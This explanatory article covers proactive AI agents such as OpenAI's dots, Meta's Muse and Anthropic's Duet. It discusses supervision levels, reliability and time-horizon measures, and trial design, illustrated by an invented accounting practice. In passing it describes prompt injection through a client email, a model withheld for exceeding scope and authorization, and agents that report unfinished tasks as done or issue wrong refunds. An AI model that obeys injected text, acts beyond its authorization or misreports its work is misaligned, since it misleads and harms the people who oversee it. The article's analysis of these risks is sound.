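# AI agents that act unprompted on personal data and systems, and how people supervise their results

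## What these agents are and what it means to supervise their results

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, and a surrounding program carries it out with a software tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. A language model alone only turns text into more text, but the loop lets it search a mailbox, fill in a form or edit a spreadsheet. A proactive agent starts work without a request for that particular work. Meta (which owns Facebook and WhatsApp), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) launched consumer versions within about six weeks in the autumn of 2026. Their agents stay connected to a person's mail, calendar, files and work systems, and return finished work, questions or warnings.

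A chatbot user reads each answer before acting on it, but someone with a proactive agent may not learn of a task until most of it is done. They therefore have to decide in advance what the agent may do without review, and afterwards how closely to check what it did.

Suppose a small accounting practice has 200 clients and three staff (the practice and all its numbers are invented). Its agent uses connectors, which are authorised links that let an agent read or change data in another service. They link it to the practice's mailbox, calendar, document folders and list of filing deadlines. Every weekday the agent writes a morning briefing, flags clients who look likely to miss a deadline, and drafts replies to client email. Most mistakes in this work do little harm, but a few are serious. A missed deadline can mean a penalty for the client, and nobody can take back an email sent with another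 client's tax papers attached.

### The agent loop

Suppose a café owner, one of the practice's 200 clients, emails to ask whether it has everything it needs for her tax return. The run starts from a goal, here a standing instruction to draft an answer whenever a client asks about missing papers. The program that operates the loop then assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive on this turn: the goal, the practice's general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier runs, and the café owner's email. The model has no other information about the situation, so it cannot take into account something she mentioned at the front desk last week if nobody wrote it down.

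The model chooses an action based on the context and writes it as a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and the details to pass to it. In this case, the call is to search the document folder for this client's bank statements for this tax year. The model has no direct access to the folder, so the program reads the call, checks it against the permissions that the practice has set, and runs the search. The result, called the observation, is eleven monthly statements and none for March. The program adds the observation to the context and calls the model again. The model then searches the mailbox, in case the statement arrived as an attachment that nobody filed, finds nothing, and drafts a message asking the client for the March statement. It ends the run by producing a closing message instead of another tool call. The program can also end a run that hits a limit on time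 or money, or pause one whose next action needs a human's consent.

Because the program is separate from the model, a permission that the program enforces holds whatever the model outputs. If the agent has no tool for sending mail, no mail goes out, whereas an instruction in the context not to send mail only makes sending less likely. The practice's instructions and the client's email both reach the model as text, so a line in an email can steer the model as if the practice had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model also determines when the task counts as finished, so "done" in an agent's report shows the accountant only that the loop ended, not that the work is right.

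Agents also need a computing environment for longer tasks. An OpenAI post for developers on giving its models one lists the practical problems: where to put intermediate files, how to avoid pasting large tables into the model's input, how to allow network access without creating a security hole, and how to handle timeouts and retries. Solving these problems is a large part of turning a prompt into a working agent, and it is separate from making the model more intelligent.

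### What makes an agent proactive

A language model computes only when a program calls it, so it cannot detect something like an unpaid invoice between calls. An assistant advertised as always on therefore needs triggers, events that start a run without a prompt from the user.

The simplest trigger is a set time. マイナビニュース's *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's assistant dots, gives the example of a weekday-morning summary of the day's appointments and the mail that needs attention. An event can also be a trigger. A dot can investigate a software bug as soon as someone mentions it in the workplace chat service Slack, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* points out that Anthropic's Claude Duet checks connected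 accounts every few hours rather than monitoring them continuously. An urgent email that arrives just after one check may go unnoticed until the next.

The remaining trigger is the agent's own inference that somebody needs help. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* repeats OpenAI's story of a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot detected this, prepared the invoice, and sent it after getting approval. Inference always depends on one of the other triggers to start the run in which it happens. It is harder to supervise than those triggers because nobody can list in advance everything a model might infer, whereas the practice can list every set time and event that starts work.

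Memory carries information from one run to the next. A program stores notes and later loads some of them into the context. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe Claude's memory since July as separate, categorised entries that the model reads and updates during conversations, and since August users have been able to edit or delete any of them in one place. In the accounting practice, the agent would store in memory that the café's financial year ends in June. A wrong year-end would also be stored there and would affect every later reply until somebody read the entry and corrected it.

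Connectors matter mainly for what they let the agent change. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector could only read and search until July 2026, when the company added tools to draft, send and organise email and to manage calendar events. Each organisation's administrator decides whether to enable these tools. If they are enabled, the agent can send a bad email in the business's name as well as write a bad summary.

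The last addition, a recent one, is a computer that keeps running when the user's own devices are off. Dots, Muse and Duet each work on a virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre) with its own browser. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, ran on the user's own computer when Anthropic previewed it in January 2026. It gained scheduled tasks in February, but could run them with no device online only from July.

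Unprompted help and action in a loop both existed before agents combined them. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip of Office 97, guessed from what users typed that they were writing a letter and offered help. It interrupted unasked but could do little, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later dropped it. Google Now, from 2012, had better data to guess from. It used calendar, location and Gmail data to show cards about traffic, flights and parcels, but it too mostly displayed information. AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards published in March 2023, called OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop towards a goal and let the model set its own sub-tasks, but a person started every run and, by default, authorised every command. Agents that operate a computer came next. NZ Herald's *Anthropic says latest AI model can control users’ computers* covered a feature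 that Anthropic opened to developers in October 2024, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a model that worked on its own computer. These still waited for a request. Isa Fulford, who worked on ChatGPT agent, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that users started every agent task at that time, and that future agents should do things without being asked.

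### The main products in December 2026

That future took about fourteen months to arrive. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported the first of the three launches on 8 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* cites an estimate by the market-research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads of Muse in its first two weeks. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), an investor's commentary written after early testing of Muse and dots, argues that most people still don't know what to use such assistants for, and that unprompted suggestions will keep them from giving up after one trial.

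The table compares the assistants from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The dots row draws on OpenAI's statement of 2 December 2026. The Muse row draws on Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), so it describes Muse as it was at launch. The Duet row combines Anthropic's release notes with launch reports by マイナビニュース and The Indian Express.

| Product | Launch | Availability | What it reads | What it may do, as its maker claims |
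|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dots | 29 September 2026 | Plus ($20 a month), Pro and Business plans in supported countries, adults only; on by default in Enterprise | Mail and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud; Google Drive; health and finance data that the user shares; other services through more than 10,000 plugins | Draft and send mail, make bookings, shop, use websites and business software. Asks before important actions and every purchase. Unprompted background research is read-only |
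| Meta's Muse | 8 September 2026 | United States at launch, on iOS, Android and the web; free for most uses, with paid plans for more | Apps that the user connects, including mail; details from earlier conversations | Use a browser, fill in forms, book travel, negotiate, send mail, buy things. Asks before sending mail or buying |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | 21 October 2026 | Research preview by waitlist, for US subscribers to the Pro and Max plans | Mail, calendar and other connected apps, with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins on offer; the memory of the user's Claude account | Schedule meetings, draft reminders for unpaid invoices, prepare and run payroll, build forecasts and web apps. Asks before sending, paying, signing or deleting. Never trades securities or moves money between accounts |

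Google and xAI compete in the same market. The Indian Express quotes a description of Google's Gemini Spark as "your 24/7 personal AI agent." CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also named Spark as a rival on the day dots launched. Digital Trends lists Grok Bot, from xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), among the products that came before dots, and Siegler saw it climbing the app charts in late October. He finds it strange that Google did not move first. Users hesitate to give a new company access to their mail and calendar, and in many cases Google already has both.

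The last column of the table needs the most caution. Anthropic built Duet to wait before sending a message, but how reliably it does so has to be measured. Anthropic has acknowledged, CNA reports, that Duet can misjudge urgency and is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets. Dots run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The day before their launch, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because, as CBS News quotes it, the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". Launching Dots and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra are consistent decisions, since they concern different models, but they show that models differ in how well they stay within their authority and that a maker can test for this.

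### One reply, supervised in three ways

The café owner in the email example had already given the practice her March statement on paper, but a colleague scanned it into another client's folder. The agent's draft asking her to send it is therefore wrong, and nothing in the draft shows the mistake.

In the closest form of supervision, directing each step, the human decides or confirms every step before the agent takes it. The agent proposes to search the document folder, and the accountant agrees. When the search returns eleven statements, she remembers an envelope at the front desk and tells the agent to look through last week's scans, so the mistake never reaches a draft. She can prevent any action, including access to a folder the agent should not open. But she has to sit through the whole task, and she could probably have written a short email faster herself.

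Approving actions means that the agent works alone but stops for consent before certain kinds of action. If the practice has included outgoing mail among these, the accountant sees a finished message with its recipient and attachments, and decides whether it should go to this client. She can still rewrite it or hold it back, but she can no longer prevent the searches, and she sees them only if she opens the record of the run. She will miss the error about March unless she happens to know about the envelope. Wrong recipients and wrong attachments are easier to catch because they are in front of her. Real use can fall between the two arrangements. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes directing the wording of an email reply but not the search that led to it. Muse went through his inbox, found an important message that he had missed and drafted a response,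 which he then edited together with the agent before it went out.

Supervising results means that a human lets the agent finish its task and then judges what it produced. Whether the human can still prevent a mistake depends on where the task ends. If the task is to "draft a reply", the agent leaves a draft in a folder, and the accountant reads it at noon along with twenty others before anything leaves the office. If the task is to "answer the client", the agent sends the email itself. By the time the accountant sees it, the café owner may have spent an hour hunting for a statement she handed in weeks ago. The accountant can apologise, correct the record and instruct the agent to check recent scans next time, but it is too late to stop this email.

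When an agent writes a single letter and asks for consent just before sending it, approving the action is almost the same as judging the result. The two differ when a task involves many outward actions. If an agent is chasing thirty clients for overdue papers, a rule requiring approval for outgoing mail would stop it thirty times, while an accountant who supervises results would get one list to review in the evening. Avoiding those interruptions is the reason to supervise results, but it only saves work if errors are rare or easy to correct.

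Users can also give consent at the start. Since November 2025, Anthropic's browser extension has offered a mode in which the user approves a plan and the agent carries it out within those bounds without asking again. The accountant judges the plan first and the result last, and sees nothing in between unless she looks. She can also compare what the agent did with the plan. Anything outside the plan is a scope violation, an action that the user did not authorise, even if it helped with the task. OpenAI claims that by December its dots had become less likely to ask again for permission that the user had already given. Fewer repeated questions save time, but they also shift the user's work from approving actions towards supervising results. Users may not notice this shift, because they haven't changed any setting.

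### Levels of automation

Engineers worked out most of these distinctions long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does all the planning. Through levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then a recommendation, and the human chooses. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it announces the action early enough for the human to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and must tell the human what it did. At level 8 it reports only if the human asks, and at level 9 only if it decides that the human should know. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

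Directing each step corresponds roughly to levels 2 to 4, or to level 5 applied to every small step. Approving actions is level 5, and supervising results is level 7. Level 6 is a useful middle ground that the practice could adopt for routine mail, with the agent sending each reply at four o'clock unless somebody stops it. The accountant would not have to approve each reply, but her silence would count as consent even when she is away.

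A proactive assistant is at different levels of this scale for different parts of its work. Anthropic says Duet waits for approval before it sends a message, which is level 5. But Duet also goes through the connected accounts every few hours and, according to The Indian Express, contacts the user only when something needs approval or attention. That part of its work is at level 9 or even 10. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the accounting practice, an approval rule can stop a bad letter, but it does nothing about an email that the agent read, judged unimportant and left out of the briefing, because no action ever came up for approval.

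*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, offers a newer scheme, with five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent as needed. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. A consultant answers the agent's questions about facts and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only at risky or pre-agreed points, and an observer watches and can halt the run. Of the three ways of supervising, directing each step matches the operator's role and part of the collaborator's, and approving actions matches the approver's. Supervising results is closest to the observer's role, but the observer watches work in progress, while the accountant with her evening list judges work after it is finished, when she can no longer halt it.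 The consultant's role matches none of the three and is easy to confuse with approval. When the agent asks the accountant which of two year-ends applies to the café, her answer supplies a fact but doesn't give the agent permission to send anything.

Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. An owner can closely direct a very capable agent, or take the risk of leaving a poor one unattended. The practice can therefore choose a different role for each kind of task. It can check once a day how the agent has sorted incoming scans, require approval for every email to a client, and have an accountant direct each step of anything that goes to the tax authority.

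## Judging whether an agent is reliable enough for the task

Before the accounting practice decides how closely to supervise each kind of work, it needs to know whether the agent can do the task at all, whether it succeeds every time, whether anyone can predict its failures, and how much harm they do. An agent might be able to draft a correct reply to the café owner but still get it wrong on one attempt in five. An agent that often fails on one recognisable kind of email may be less trouble than one that fails rarely but at random, because staff can stop giving it those emails.

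Most published scores show only how often an agent completed a set of tasks on a single attempt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed a fuller scheme from aviation, nuclear power and car-making. They divide reliability into consistency (whether repeated attempts turn out the same), robustness (whether the agent copes when the wording or surroundings change), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm follows when it breaks a rule). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, running every task five times. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that need web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Tau-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 airline tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds.

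The tested models came out over 24 months, between early 2024 and mid-2026. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable, with moderate reliability gains on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the test did not include GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots.

### Succeeding every time

Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a task takes 50 steps, and any error ruins it. If errors are independent, the agent has a 0.99^50, or 60.5%, chance of finishing correctly. To finish 99% of such tasks correctly, it would have to get about 99.98% of its steps right, or make roughly one error in 5,000 steps. The same arithmetic applies to repeated tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of drafting each letter correctly has only a 43% chance of getting eight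 in a row right.

Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly because they can recover from errors. An agent that opens the wrong client's folder may notice the wrong name on the statements and go back. If it corrects half of its errors, the 50-step success rate rises from 60.5% to about 78%.

Agents also repeat errors, so the assumption that their attempts are independent doesn't hold. For example, if an agent has the wrong year-end in its memory, it will probably get the café's deadline wrong on every attempt. Imagine two agents that each succeed on 90% of attempts across 100 tasks. The first has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt, so it gets eight successes in a row on 43% of tasks. The second always succeeds at 90 of the tasks and always fails at the other ten, so it gets eight in a row on 90% of them. Staff would have to check everything the first agent produces, but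 with the second they could find the ten tasks it fails and do those themselves.

Most agents are somewhere between the two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count across all of METR's data, in which an agent's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent.

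Researchers use two similar-looking measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For the erratic agent above, pass@8 is practically 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@8 is the right measure for a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code and keep whichever passes the tests. The practice needs pass^8 because it sends one letter to each client and has no such test.

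Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an outcome consistency score. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and they average it over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed. The erratic agent would score 0.64 and the other agent would score 1. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the score is only useful alongside the success rate.

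Outcome consistency was low for every model they tested, even though they had turned off the deliberate randomness in how language models choose words wherever a model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and server load. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to tackle a task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. This may not matter for the café owner's letter, but it makes the record of a run harder to audit. The amount of computing an agent used also varied widely between runs of the same task.

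Conditions also change between runs. To measure robustness, the team reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail 20% of the time, and altered details such as date formats. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording hurt many of them. The practice should therefore treat a rewritten instruction as a change to the agent. If an accountant replaces "ask for missing papers" with "chase outstanding documents", the agent may do worse even though she means the same thing.

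### Predicting failures and limiting their harm

If an agent's confidence were a good guide to its errors, an accountant could read the doubtful drafts and skim the others. The agent would need to be well calibrated and to discriminate well. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the drafts it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. It discriminates well if it rates the drafts it got right higher than the ones it got wrong. An agent that gets 80% of its drafts right and rates every draft at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the accountant decide which drafts to read.

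Discrimination is measured as the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success received the higher rating. Random ratings would give 50%. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own work after finishing, calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent's doubts may therefore be worth acting on in structured work with fixed rules, such as checking which papers have arrived. In open-ended research, its confidence is a poor reason to skip a check, and some agents also report a task as done when it isn't.

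The harm from failures needs its own measure, because a success rate counts a clumsy sentence and a misdirected tax return as one failure each. The team's safety score is based on rules such as not exposing personal data and not making changes without authority. A language model reads the record of each run and marks violations as low, medium or high in severity, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. To get the score, the team multiplies the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtracts the result from 1.

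Suppose the practice examines 100 drafts and finds violations in four (all numbers are invented). Three are minor, and the other attaches one client's tax return to another client's letter. The average severity of the four violations is 0.44, and the safety score is about 0.98. That score looks excellent even though the drafts include the mistake the practice most wants to avoid. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

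On tau-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for an accounting practice. The method also has weaknesses, because the judge is a language model and can be wrong, the team tested only one agent program per benchmark, and the two benchmarks cover a small part of what assistants do.

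How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how people supervise it. According to the paper, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. If an agent gets 10% of the letters it drafts for an accountant wrong, an accountant who reads every draft has to rewrite some of them, but an agent that sends the letters itself sends the wrong ones too.

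### Time horizons

Developers and commentators often describe progress in agents by a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which introduced the measure, pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes with the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

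In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, because they can't show the upper limit of a model that solves most of the hardest ones. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already very uncertain, at 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

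A 50% success rate is far too low for unattended client work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the same objection to the whole chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and calls for results at 95% or 99%. The philosopher Toby Ord had already tried to calculate the task lengths for higher success rates from the 50% horizon. His *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, as the amount of a radioactive material does over time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/h. With a horizon of 16 hours, this predicts 80% success on tasks of about 5.2 hours and 99% success on tasks of about 14 minutes.

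METR's 80% figure is about three-fifths of that prediction, so the model fails more often on shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggests. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the gap is wider still. Ord had already changed his mind by then. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's model, a Weibull curve, adds a number k to the formula, making the chance of success 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)^k. A k of 1 gives Ord's original model. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents, which considerably lowers the predicted chance of success on short tasks.

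| Success rate | Constant failure rate, from 16 hours | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6), from 16 hours | METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | At least 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | None published |

The two formulas differ by a factor of about 17 at 99% reliability, where an estimate is most needed. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

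Zhao shows that the falling failure rate may not even describe what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and half are hard, with a horizon of 2 hours, and that the failure rate within each kind is constant. From very short tasks to two-hour tasks, the combined success rate falls by 27%. From eight-hour to ten-hour tasks, it falls by only 6.5%, because the agent already fails at nearly all the hard tasks by then. The combined curve makes the agent look steadier the longer it works, but only because easy tasks make up a growing share of its successes.

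Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these explanations. In Zhao's model, if the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of four straight successes should therefore be a quarter of the usual 50% horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found it to be only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, averaged over AI models, so attempts at the same task agree more than the simple model predicts. Either failure becomes more likely as an agent proceeds, or human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Deciding between these would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

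Other evidence suggests that the time a task takes a person is a loose measure of its difficulty for AI, particularly for the small jobs that make up much of office work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Knowing that one letter takes three minutes and another takes 25 therefore gives the practice little help in predicting which of them the agent will get wrong. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly change how fast they double.

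METR's professionals also start each task without background. An accountant who has known the café for ten years might answer the owner's email in five minutes, while a temporary worker would need half an hour to find the papers and learn the history. On METR's measure, this is closer to a half-hour task. The agent usually starts with as little background as the temporary worker.

The biggest problem for the practice is that the tasks include only work a program can score automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses these limits, which METR itself acknowledges. A coding agent can run its tests, see them fail and try again, but an agent writing to a client cannot test the letter by sending it.

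METR began to address this on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An accountant makes judgments of that kind when she decides whether a client's explanation for missing receipts is believable, and a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't show how well an agent would make them.

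### Results on office and computer work

Some of the most useful figures come from real work that people delegated to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

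TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same data. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Drafting client letters is probably closest to communication, but OpenAI's researchers are expert users and their messages are not tax correspondence.

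These rates are far below what METR's chart suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reached 80% success on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with the 4 hours he reads off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's own figure is 3 hours 6 minutes, so the gap is almost as large. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and company staff know their own work better than METR's contractors know its tasks. But unclear requests and broken tools are also part of ordinary office work, so the lower figures are the safer guide for this use of agents.

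Benchmarks of computer use have become longer and more realistic. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Yuan and colleagues, contains 108 desktop workflows, with 31 self-hosted websites. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. An agent takes more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. An agent that got 99% of steps right and never recovered from an error would finish only about 8% of 250-step tasks, so any agent that does much better is either more accurate or correcting its own mistakes.

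OSWorld 2.0 reports full completion separately from partial credit, which matters when reading a headline score. If every task has ten equally weighted requirements and an agent always meets nine of them, its partial score is 90% and its full completion rate is zero. Partial credit helps a developer see whether an agent is improving. But a tax return with one wrong figure out of ten is still wrong, and the accountant may spend more time finding the error than the agent saved her.

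Scores on the same benchmark may also come from quite different agents. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a program for running agents on long tasks, gave its agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, while most of the official results are for agents that only click and type. The same model, in the same configuration, did the work and helped to score it. When a task needed information or authorisation from the user, a language model played the user. A good result in such a test is weak evidence of how the agent would behave with a busy accountant who gives short or contradictory answers.

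*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an even broader test, Agents' Last Exam, with more than 1,000 tasks contributed by experts from 55 professional fields. Agents use real software, and graders compare the finished files with hidden reference answers. Checking the files is closer to supervising results than checking which buttons the agent pressed, but it depends on the reference answers being right. An audit of the original tau-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on the corrected set than on the full one, and the agents seemed much less overconfident, because some of the confident answers marked wrong in the full set had been correct.

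Tau-bench was an early test of repeated success. When the software company Sierra released it in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of completing a retail task eight times in a row was below 25%. Those scores are out of date, but pass^k, the measure of repeated success, is still in use. In a successor, tau²-bench (2025), the simulated customer can also act, for instance by changing settings on a phone, so the agent has to guide someone else through part of the job. The practice's agent has to do the same when it needs a client to find and scan a document.

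*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard in 2.5% of projects. The models are now more than a year old, so the score doesn't measure current assistants, but the standard is the right one for the practice because its clients will not accept work that is only partly correct.

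All of these benchmarks give the agent a task. Separate tests measure a different ability, which is whether a proactive agent picks the right moment to start a task.

### Running a trial on past cases

No benchmark contains the practice's clients, templates or filing habits, so the practice has to run its own trial. It can begin with a random sample of last year's client emails. Staff who choose the emails by hand will tend to pick the straightforward ones they remember, and leaving out harder cases, such as the client with two businesses and an odd year-end, will make the agent look better than it is.

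The agent should work on a copy of the mailbox and folders as they stood when each email arrived, and should have no tool for sending mail. If the copy includes later messages, the agent can find the accountant's real reply and reproduce it. Staff also need to clear the agent's memory between attempts, or it may carry an answer from one to the next.

Before the first run, an accountant writes down what a correct reply to each email must contain and which mistakes would be minor, moderate or serious. A colleague checks her answers, because experience with tau-bench suggests that some will be wrong. The agent attempts every case five times with the model and instructions the practice intends to use. Staff judge the draft and the record of actions rather than the agent's closing message, and note any serious error even if the rest of the draft is good. They can repeat a few cases with reworded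 instructions to see whether the results change.

In an invented example, the practice tests the agent on 60 emails, five times each, which gives 300 drafts. The agent gets 48 emails right every time and 4 wrong every time. The other 8 have mixed results, with 24 of 40 drafts correct. That makes 264 correct drafts, or 88%. If errors were spread randomly across the drafts at that rate, only about 32 emails would have five correct drafts, so the failures are clearly concentrated. The accountant finds that the four emails that always failed all come from clients with an unusual year-end. She can give those clients to a colleague, or correct the agent's notes and test again. The eight mixed emails are harder to deal with, because an agent that is right three times out of five will sometimes produce a correct draft when somebody checks.

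Suppose none of the 300 drafts contained a serious error, such as including another client's papers, and the practice wants to claim that such errors occur in fewer than 1% of drafts. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent drafts would be 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 5% at 299 drafts. About 300 error-free drafts therefore support "under 1%" at 95% confidence. Supporting "under 5%" takes only 59 error-free drafts, and "under 0.1%" takes about 3,000. If one serious error turns up, the practice needs 473 drafts in total, with no second error, to support "under 1%".

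The 300 drafts don't meet this standard, however, because they come from only 60 emails. An agent that handles one email safely will probably do so again, so four more attempts at it add little information about other emails. Sixty emails with no serious errors support only a claim of "under 5%". To claim "under 1%", the practice needs about 300 different emails with one attempt at each. It also needs repeated attempts at the same emails to check whether the agent is consistent.

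With 200 clients, the practice can probably find 300 past emails, but 3,000 suitable ones would be much harder to find, and somebody would have to read every draft. Testing is the wrong way to guard against a mistake that the practice can't accept even once in a thousand letters. It is less work to have a program check that the client number on each attachment matches the recipient, or to require a person to approve anything with an attachment before it is sent. The practice should keep the 60 emails and test the agent on them again whenever it rewrites the instructions or the maker changes the model, because the earlier results came from an agent that it no longer uses.

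## Giving an agent access to accounts and data

The trial ran on a copy of the practice's mail, where a mistake couldn't harm anyone. For live work, the practice has to connect real accounts and decide which ones to include, whether the agent may change anything in them, how long its access lasts, whose name it acts under, and what it may remember afterwards. These decisions limit the harm from every later mistake; for example, the agent can't leak files from a folder it has no access to.

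People often give an agent access to accounts without noticing. A dot can use connections its owner has already made in ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. Somebody who linked a cloud drive last year to summarise one report may therefore have given the agent access to the whole drive. The practice should first remove old connections, then add one only when a job needs it. The morning briefing needs the calendar and the list of deadlines, but not the practice's own payroll.

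### Permission to read and permission to change

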